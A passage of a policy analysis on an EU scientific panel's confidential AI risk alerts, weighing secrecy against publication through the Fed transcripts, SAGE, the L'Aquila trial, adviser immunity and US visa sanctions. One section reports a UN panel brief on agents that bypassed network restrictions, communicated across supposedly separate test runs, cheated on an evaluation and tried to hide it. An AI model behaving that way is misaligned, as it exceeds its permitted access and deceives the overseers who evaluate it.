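Even if Article 12 covers alerts, its exceptions are poorly suited to them. An alert that explained how to break into hospital software might contain no trade secrets, and the exceptions do not mention public safety. To withhold such an alert, the AI Office would have to argue that hospital security is a strategic interest of the Union, which is plausible, or rely on other confidentiality rules. It could also publish the alert with the dangerous passages blacked out.

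Panel members could not safely publish an alert themselves, because the Commission can dismiss them for disclosing confidential information.

A journalist might still find out whether an alert exists. EU law lets any resident ask the Commission for its documents, and the Commission must normally reply within 15 working days. It can withhold documents to protect public security, a company's commercial interests or an investigation. But if someone asked for every qualified alert received since June 2026, the Commission would have to say that it had none or give a reason for withholding those it had.

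### Reasons for secrecy and openness

People may speak less freely when they expect outsiders to read what they say. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, made this argument to Congress in 1993. He said that members of the Fed's interest-rate committee tested half-formed ideas on each other and often changed their minds. He feared that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" if the public could soon read these discussions. A panel member who suspects a flaw in her own experiment might likewise keep quiet about it if the discussion were public.

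The other arguments for secrecy mostly concern the alert itself. Publishing it could show attackers how to misuse a model, reveal confidential company files, or move markets. Biogen's shares rose by more than 40% in a day in November 2020, when the FDA published its staff's favourable comments on aducanumab, and fell by more than a quarter on the first trading day after the committee's votes. An AI company's shares could fall similarly because of an alert that officials close two weeks later.

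Openness lets other scientists repeat the panel's tests and find its mistakes, perhaps before officials act on them. It also makes it harder for the AI Office to ignore a well-founded alert, and helps the public trust a decision to close an unfounded one.

The panel can avoid much of this conflict by keeping its discussions private and publishing its conclusions. Members could then speak candidly, though the published conclusions could still lower a company's share price.

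### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Economists could later test Greenspan's fear on his own committee, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). The Fed had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and members believed staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, Greenspan revealed that staff had typed up and kept transcripts all along. The Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts and soon decided to publish future ones with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they knew outsiders would read it.

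Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied 72 meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee from 1989 to 1997. They measured disagreement by what members said in discussion, because members who argued with Greenspan often voted with him anyway. After the committee decided in 1993 to publish its transcripts, members became less likely to disagree with his proposals. An earlier version of the paper (2004) reported this effect both for the current interest rate and for the committee's stated leaning on future policy.

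*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) examined how the members talked over the same years. The researchers counted words, questions and numbers, and used software to sort the discussion into topics. They analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately: a review of the economy, for which members prepare, and a more spontaneous debate about policy. In the policy debate, the average member spoke about 30% more words after 1993 but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. This suggests that members were reading more prepared speeches and arguing less.

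Some of that change may have had other causes. For example, the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which could have removed short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with veterans, since people still building a reputation should care more about how they look in a transcript.

In the policy debate, newer members cut back on questions more than veterans did and kept to fewer topics. They also became more likely to go along with Greenspan, though the effect was small, about 3.5% for a member with 20 years' less experience. In the review of the economy, however, newer members cited more figures and raised a wider range of topics than before, relative to veterans, apparently because they had prepared more thoroughly. Their colleagues, particularly Greenspan, also took up their topics more often. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefit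 of better preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity.

Influence over a meeting's topics is a loose measure of good advice, since colleagues can take up a bad idea. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to estimate how often members recommended the right policy, using a statistical model of the committee's deliberations from 1970 to 2008. In the model, the right policy depends on whether the economy is in a boom or a recession. They found that publishing the transcripts reduced dissent but made correct recommendations more likely overall, with the improvement in recessions outweighing the harm in booms. The improvement came mainly from members suppressing their personal leanings towards high or low interest rates to look competent and unbiased.

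This result depends heavily on the model, because nobody can directly observe what each member knew. The studies also all concern the same change at one committee, so they are less independent than they look. Together they still weaken Greenspan's argument. Publication probably did reduce open disagreement, as he feared, but that did not necessarily make the advice worse.

The EU panel could lose more from conformity than the FOMC did. The FOMC has to choose an interest rate at every meeting, so even a timid member takes part in a decision. If a timid member of the panel keeps an early suspicion to herself, the panel may never have a draft alert to discuss. On the other hand, some panel members have strong opinions about AI, and might set them aside more carefully if they expected others to read their reasoning.

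### SAGE during the pandemic

The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) became much more open during the COVID-19 pandemic. At first the government kept the group's membership secret, saying this protected members' safety and shielded them from lobbying. In April 2020 The Guardian reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief political adviser, had attended SAGE meetings. The government replied that he was not a member. He may well have done no harm, but the secrecy kept outsiders from judging whether he had influenced the advice.

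David King, a former government chief scientific adviser, soon set up a rival group called Independent SAGE, which met in public online. In May the government named most of SAGE's members, and later that month it began to publish SAGE's minutes. These summarised the group's shared view without attributing remarks to individuals, so members could still argue freely.

On 21 September 2020 SAGE advised the government to consider a short national lockdown, known as a "circuit breaker". The public learned of this advice on 12 October, when the government published the minutes, hours after Boris Johnson, the prime minister, had announced milder regional restrictions. The next day Keir Starmer, the leader of the opposition, called for a circuit breaker. Johnson announced a national lockdown on 31 October. Infections were rising fast by then, so he might have done the same if the minutes had stayed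 secret. But because they were published, people could ask him why he had rejected the advice.

Publicity also led to abuse of several of the scientists. In June 2021 two men accosted Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer and SAGE's co-chair, in a London park, though SAGE's openness was probably not the cause, since Whitty was already famous from television. The EU panel's members already accept some of this risk because their names are public. Publishing how each of them voted on an alert would increase it.

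### The UN panel's first thematic brief

The UN's AI panel has to rely on publicity. On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly, it published a brief on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

According to the panel's page for the brief, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, it drew on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. The brief therefore mostly interpreted facts that were already public. The agents had bypassed network restrictions, communicated between test runs meant to be separate, and tried to hide that they had cheated. In a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the brief attributes this to a goal the developers "had not assigned", namely cheating on the evaluation.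 It argues that making such a system more capable can worsen the problem, because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel wrote that stopping this attack did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. It said the immediate lesson was the neglect of basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The brief did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when one might happen, and it made no recommendations because the panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

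Much of this caution disappeared in the news. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a story from the UN's own news service reposted by Global Issues, presented the brief as a call for action. The press release had encouraged this by quoting panel member Qinghua Lu, who said "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* went further, reporting that the UN had called for a comprehensive review of the technology. If the EU panel published an alert based on a "reason to suspect", many outlets would probably report in their headlines that the model was dangerous.

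UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the brief the same day and encouraged experts from AI laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). In the same statement, he welcomed a separate declaration, launched by Finland and Norway, that called for mandatory testing before release and for UN members to explore a new international institution for the most advanced models. Twenty-two countries adopted the declaration, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The United States and China did not join, according to the Greek report *AI* from enikos.gr.

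The brief is unlikely to have caused this declaration, because governments normally agree on the text of a declaration before the day they launch it. The Hugging Face attack was a more obvious cause, since the declaration refers to it.

On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to agree by next year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A day later he told the Security Council that the panel "gives all countries the same evidence to work from", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. The panel's findings should also inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to Legit.ng's *As AI agents evolve, UN panel calls for stronger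 safety measures*.

So far, no AI company appears to have announced a change in its practices because of the brief. The EU panel's less public work had a more direct effect in about the same time, because the Commission included some of the panel's questions in binding requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The comparison is a little unfair to the UN panel because it writes for governments worldwide, many of which have few AI experts. Publishing is an easy way to reach them, and its effects may take years to appear. The panel also plans to post updated versions of the brief and list the earlier ones beside them, so readers can see what has changed. The EU panel can correct an alert through its secure interface, but outsiders will not see the correction unless someone publishes it.

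### Publishing some things, or publishing later

The EU panel could avoid much of the harm from publicity by delaying publication of its alerts. The Fed's five-year delay would be far too long, because by then the model would probably be obsolete and many of the members would have left. Security researchers offer a better precedent, since they often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. The Secretariat could publish each alert once the provider had fixed the problem, or after 90 days at the latest, unless the AI Office gave the panel a written reason to wait longer.

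In the invented hospital case, the panel sent its alert on 26 February 2027, so the public would see it by 27 May. By then, the AI Office would have made its first decision, in April, and the hospitals would have had three months to repair their software. If they had not repaired it, the Secretariat could leave the description of the attack out of the published alert.

A published alert could include the minority's reasons. The nine members who voted against the hospital alert might explain why they thought a skilled attacker did not need the model. This would be fair to the company and would help outside researchers see which claim to test next. The Fed studies give a reason to leave out the names, because newer members seem to hold back when outsiders can attribute remarks to them. Colleagues in a small field might still guess who wrote the dissent. The Bank of England publishes how each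 member of its Monetary Policy Committee voted, but those members set interest rates themselves and should answer for their decisions, whereas panel members only advise.

Announcing immediately that an alert exists is riskier. A notice that named the model could hurt the company before officials had examined the evidence. Without a name, journalists would question every large developer, and suspicion could fall on the wrong one. Publishing an annual count of alerts sent, closed and followed by measures would be much safer. It would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker, and the public would at least know whether the panel had ever used its power.

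The panel may not need a change in the law for any of this. Under Article 8, its rules of procedure must ensure that it follows the regulation's transparency principles, so the rules could include a timetable for publishing alerts. But the Secretariat has to agree to them, and the AI Office might not welcome a timetable that revealed which alerts it had closed.

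## Legal exposure of scientists who give risk advice

Experts whose advice becomes public may have to defend it in court. In 2012 a judge in L'Aquila, Italy, sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison each over advice they had given a week before an earthquake. Higher courts cleared the scientists, but the case lasted more than five years.

### The meeting of 31 March 2009

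Small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila since December 2008, and many residents were frightened. Guido Bertolaso, head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, called a meeting in the city of the Major Risks Commission, which advises the government on natural disasters. Officially, the meeting was meant to give residents all the available information about the tremors. But Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila, il verbale della Commissione* quotes a phone call, intercepted by investigators, in which Bertolaso told a regional official that he wanted to silence "any imbecile" and calm people's worries. He described the meeting as a media operation.

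According to the charges, reproduced in Tribunale di L'Aquila's *Motivazione* (2012), the experts said that nobody can predict earthquakes and that a series of small tremors is no reason to expect a large one. They thought a strong earthquake like the area's 1703 earthquake was unlikely in the short term, but could not rule it out. These statements were mostly defensible, though small tremors do slightly raise the chance of a large one.

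Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, went much further in a television interview recorded before the meeting. He said there was no danger, and that scientists kept telling him the situation was favourable because the tremors were steadily releasing energy. This was wrong. An earthquake releases about 32 times as much energy as one a magnitude smaller, so it would take more than 30,000 tremors of magnitude 3.3 to match the energy of one earthquake of magnitude 6.3.

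An earthquake of that size struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April and killed more than 300 people. Some victims' relatives said their families used to go outside after a tremor, but stayed in bed that night because the experts had reassured them.

### The charge and the verdicts

The prosecutor charged the seven men with negligent homicide and negligent injury. He alleged that they had assessed the risk superficially and given the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. According to the indictment, this was the only reason 37 of the dead and five injured people had stayed indoors. Nature (2011) explained before the trial that the prosecutor had not accused anyone of failing to predict the earthquake.

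To convict the experts, the judge had to accept that they had been careless and that their carelessness had changed what particular families did that night. The second point is unusually hard to prove, because other people and the victims' own habits could also have influenced the families' decisions.

After 31 hearings, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven defendants on 22 October 2012. Their sentences were two years longer than prosecutors had requested, according to Physics World. Billi blamed the experts for their "conscious and uncritical" part in Bertolaso's media operation. Blitz Quotidiano reported that he wrote that reassurance was the effect of their conduct, not the conduct itself. A scientist could therefore be guilty without saying anything reassuring, if his careless assessment let officials reassure people. Billi cited the draft minutes, in which the regional official thanked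 the experts for statements that would let her reassure people.

The appeal court cleared the six scientists on 10 November 2014, and Italy's highest criminal court confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court* by INGV, the national earthquake-monitoring institute where two of the defendants had worked. De Bernardinis remained guilty, but the appeal judges cut his sentence to two years and suspended it. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reported that they cleared him over 16 deaths and upheld his conviction over 13 others. Another court acquitted Bertolaso in 2016 and found nothing criminal in his phone call, according to AGI (2016).

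The higher courts considered the commission's scientific assessment essentially correct, and held De Bernardinis responsible for what he had told the public. This distinction is sensible, but it leaves the scientists with little legal reason to correct an official who misrepresents them. If one of the six had gone on television to say that the tremors were not making the city safer, some residents might have left their homes that night.

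The acquittals were painful for the victims' families, who had claimed damages in the criminal case. In 2015 the state demanded that some of them repay, within 30 days and with interest, the money they had received after the first verdict, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *L'Aquila, Protezione civile a terremotati*. In 2024 judges refused damages to the families of students who had died, according to L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024).

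### How the case affected advice in Italy

International scientific bodies warned that the risk of prosecution might deter scientists from advising governments, according to Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter*. Luciano Maiani, the physicist who led the Major Risks Commission in 2012, announced his resignation the day after the earthquake experts were convicted. He said the commission's members could not work calmly under such conditions.

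Scientists who kept advising had a reason to warn more often. In January 2013, a few days after a moderate earthquake in Garfagnana, a mountainous area of Tuscany, officials passed on a warning that more shocks could follow. Thousands of people spent the night outdoors, but no strong earthquake came. Some commentators blamed the L'Aquila verdict for this caution. In June an earthquake of about magnitude 5 struck nearby. The seismologists had been right to worry, but the people who slept in their cars in January had gained nothing by doing so.

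These are only anecdotes, and nobody appears to have measured how the trial changed Italian experts' advice. In 2011, an international commission that the Italian government had set up after the earthquake recommended that scientists regularly publish the probability of strong shocks and that authorities decide in advance what to do at each level of probability. A seismologist who gave more warnings after 2012 may have been following this advice rather than protecting himself.

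Legal scholars expected the final judgment to encourage caution too. In *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017), which examined the highest court's reasons, contributor Domenico Notaro welcomed the court's retreat from its 2010 ruling on a deadly landslide at Sarno, near Naples. In that ruling, the court had expected officials to plan for the worst possible outcome. But Notaro thought the new test still allowed courts to convict people for ignoring poorly understood risks. Anyone subject to it would do best to warn about every danger they could not rule out, whether or not the warning helped.

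### Immunity for members of the three bodies

Immunity partly determines whether an AI adviser could face a similar trial. The EU's Protocol on Privileges and Immunities protects officials from legal proceedings over what they say, write or do in their official capacity, even after they leave office. But the scientific panel's members are not officials, and the European Commission's implementing regulation does not mention immunity or promise to pay their legal costs.

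The Protocol also covers members of the Union's "advisory bodies", but a judge could reasonably decide that this term does not extend to a panel the Commission created by regulation. The EU treaties use it for two much older institutions, the Economic and Social Committee and the Committee of the Regions. A national court could ask the EU's Court of Justice to settle the question, but the answer would probably take more than a year, and the panel member would need a lawyer throughout.

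People who serve on WHO committees are immune from legal process over their words and acts in that role, under a 1947 convention on the UN's specialised agencies. This protection continues after they leave, though WHO can waive it. The immunity applies only in countries that have accepted the convention, and the United States has not.

Most voting members of the FDA's advisory committees are special government employees, a category for people who work for the federal government no more than 130 days a year. If someone sues them for negligence in that work, the government normally takes their place as the defendant. A state prosecutor who charged one of them over committee advice would also have to overcome the constitutional protection federal officers have when carrying out their duties.

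A member of the EU panel is unlikely to face a prosecution like the one in L'Aquila. The panel has no duty to send an alert, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that staying silent was a crime. In the invented hospital case, a member would be at greater risk if she told a journalist that hospitals had no need to hurry with their repairs. If a hospital relied on this and patients died in an attack, her position would resemble that of De Bernardinis. Even then, the prosecutor would have to deal with the attackers' responsibility for the deaths, a complication absent in L'Aquila.

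### Claims by a company after a false alarm

A company whose model turned out to be harmless would be more likely to sue for damages. Under Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Union must compensate people for damage that its institutions or servants unlawfully cause in their work. The company would have to show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects it, and that the breach directly caused it a real loss. An alert based on a careful test that later proved misleading would almost certainly not meet this standard, because the AI Act requires only a reason to suspect a danger.

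Article 340 makes the Union pay damages, but it does not stop the company from suing a panel member personally in a national court. The member would have to rely on immunity, which is uncertain, or on the ordinary defences in that country's defamation law.

A libel suit can burden a scientist even if it never reaches a judgment. In 2007 the British cardiologist Peter Wilmshurst criticised a trial of a heart device made by NMT Medical, an American company, in remarks to a journalist at a conference in the United States. NMT sued him for libel in England. He spent years defending himself, and the case ended in 2011 only because the company went out of business.

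In 2024 the EU adopted a directive against lawsuits that companies and powerful individuals use to silence critics. It lets defendants in cross-border civil cases ask a judge to dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early. If the case is abusive, the judge can penalize the claimant and make them pay the defendant's costs. Member states had until May 2026 to put the directive into national law. It protects people who take part in public debate, a term it defines broadly enough that it probably covers an alert, even a confidential one. But it does not help against a claim that has some merit or apply to criminal charges.

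The directive also does not cover courts outside the EU. Some of the panel's members work in England, and an AI company could sue them there. Such claims have become harder to win in England since Wilmshurst's case, because a company must now show that the statement caused it serious financial loss or probably will. Members who live in the EU have some protection, because courts there can refuse to enforce a foreign judgment from an abusive case.

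A member's legal exposure may depend largely on whether they were speaking for the panel. An alert that 31 members have adopted is the panel's work, so the case for Union liability and immunity is strong. A blog post by one of them about the same test is private speech, and the Union has no obvious duty to defend it. Members who want to publish their results should probably wait until after the panel's vote and stay close to the alert's wording.

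No lawsuit by a drug company against an Emergency Committee member has tested the WHO convention, but UN experts' immunity has been challenged in a similar way. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who monitored the independence of judges for the UN, gave a magazine interview in 1995 about business influence on Malaysia's courts. Companies and others sued him for defamation, seeking more than $100 million in total. Malaysian courts let the first case proceed, and it took until 1999 for the International Court of Justice to advise that he was immune because he had spoken as a UN expert.

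A company insulted by an adviser at an FDA committee meeting would usually be unable to recover damages from anyone. The government replaces the adviser as defendant, and the law that allows people to sue the government for negligence excludes claims of libel, slander and misrepresentation. This is harsh on a company that an adviser has treated unfairly, but the company can respond in the same public meeting. The subject of a confidential EU alert may not know what it needs to respond to.

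### Penalties for disclosing secrets

Members of the EU panel must keep secret what they learn through its work, and under Article 339 of the treaty this duty continues after their term ends. The duty specifically includes information about companies and their business relations. The regulation sets no fine for a breach, though it allows the Commission to take "all appropriate measures" besides dismissal. A company whose information was disclosed could sue the member under national law on trade secrets. If the documents were classified, the member could also face criminal charges in some countries.

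Commission officials can do serious harm by breaking a confidence. In 1973 Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission documents about the company's illegal pricing of vitamins. The Commission later passed on copies that helped the company identify him. Switzerland arrested him for economic espionage, and his wife killed herself while he was in custody. In 1985 the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to compensate him for half the damage, and blamed Adams for the rest because he had not warned officials that he could be identified. A whistleblower who sends documents to a panel member runs a similar risk if the member handles them carelessly.

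The penalties are more explicit in the United States. A federal employee who unlawfully discloses a company's trade secrets can go to prison for up to a year, and the same rule applies to the FDA's advisers while they serve. WHO asks its experts to sign a confidentiality undertaking and can stop using those who break it. The WHO experts' immunity would probably not cover a leak, because leaking is not part of their official functions.

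The hardest case would be that of a panel member who thinks the AI Office has wrongly closed an alert about an urgent danger. EU whistleblower law sometimes protects people who go public when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act, and the AI Act applies that law to breaches of its own rules. But a cautious lawyer would advise the panel member not to go public, because it is unclear whether an outside expert on the panel qualifies for this protection, or whether a dangerous model counts as a breach if its provider has followed the rules.

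### Visa bans and sanctions

A foreign government can punish an adviser without going to court. In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, announced that the United States would refuse visas to foreigners it considered responsible for censoring Americans. According to *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), an internal memo extended the policy to people "complicit in" censorship and to their close relatives, and gave fining an online platform as one example of censorship.

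On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X about $140 million under the Digital Services Act. Later that month, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred five Europeans from the United States. Only one of them, the former commissioner Thierry Breton, had ever held power over the platforms. The other four led private organisations that documented hate speech, rated news sites for disinformation or helped victims of online abuse. One of them, Imran Ahmed, was a permanent US resident and needed an emergency court order to avoid detention.

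No AI adviser is publicly known to have lost a visa under this policy. Members of the EU panel still have reason to watch it, because their names and CVs are online and they help the Commission regulate American companies. In December 2025, the State Department told consular officers to search some applicants' CVs and LinkedIn profiles for work on misinformation, content moderation or "compliance". An alert about harmful manipulation by a chatbot would be easier to call censorship than one about cyberattacks.

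In July 2026 Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy because it probably punishes people for taking one side of a political debate. His ruling was preliminary, and it may protect the panel's members less than it protects independent researchers. *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers* (Tagliasacchi and Snyder, 2026) notes that Boasberg accepted the government may have a legitimate interest in excluding foreign officials who censor speech in the United States. The panel's members are not officials, but they work much more closely with officials than Ahmed did.

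The case also provides some evidence of how such threats change experts' behaviour. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which brought the case, told the court that some of its foreign members had narrowed their research, stopped speaking in public or avoided conferences, and that a few planned to leave the country. The coalition had to show harm to sue, so it had a reason to stress these effects, but they are plausible for people whose homes and jobs depend on a visa.

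Financial sanctions can be worse than a visa ban. In July 2025 the US government sanctioned Francesca Albanese, an Italian lawyer who reports to the UN on the Palestinian territories, for urging the International Criminal Court to prosecute Israelis and Americans. The sanctions order forbids anyone under US jurisdiction to provide her with "funds, goods, or services", with some exceptions for her daughter and her flat in Washington. A judge blocked the sanctions in May 2026. In June, *Cali v. Trump* (D.C. Cir. 2026) allowed the government to enforce them again during its appeal. Two of the three judges wrote that the US Constitution does not protect what foreigners say abroad.

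Albanese's immunity as a UN expert did not protect her from US sanctions. The same sanctions could cut off an AI researcher's access to American cloud services and AI models, leaving her unable to run the tests needed to support an alert. The order used against Albanese concerns only the International Criminal Court, so the president would need a new one to sanction people who advise AI regulators.

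Politicians can also put pressure on experts in their own country. A committee of the US House of Representatives demanded documents from the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied disinformation, and private opponents sued it. The observatory lost its funding and leaders and closed. Experts also face abuse from the public. In a 2021 Nature survey of 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19, 15% said they had received death threats. Scientists who had suffered abuse were probably more likely to respond, so the true share may be lower.

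### How fear could bias an alert

An expert will warn too rarely if she fears a lawsuit and too often if she fears blame for staying silent. In the earlier example, where a missed alert was 20 times as bad as a false one, the threshold for sending an alert was about 5%. If a panel member's fear of being sued makes a false alert seem five times as bad as before, her threshold rises to 5/(5 + 20), or 20%. If she instead fears public blame so much that a missed alert seems five times as bad as before, it falls to 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%.

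After 2012, Italian seismologists had more to fear from staying silent than from raising a false alarm. Members of the EU panel seem to face the opposite risk. A company or foreign government harmed by a false alert knows who issued it and can sue or punish them, but the victims of a danger the panel missed may never learn that it considered the model. Members may still worry that missing a danger would hurt their reputations, especially if they have warned publicly about AI for years, but this is a much weaker threat than a lawsuit from one of the world's richest companies.

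The Commission could reduce this bias cheaply by promising to pay for the defence of any member sued over good-faith panel work. It could also state publicly that it regards members as immune for that work. That statement would not bind a court, but it would help a member's defence. Neither measure should cover a member who knowingly includes false test results in an alert, because a company harmed by those results should have a legal remedy against that member.
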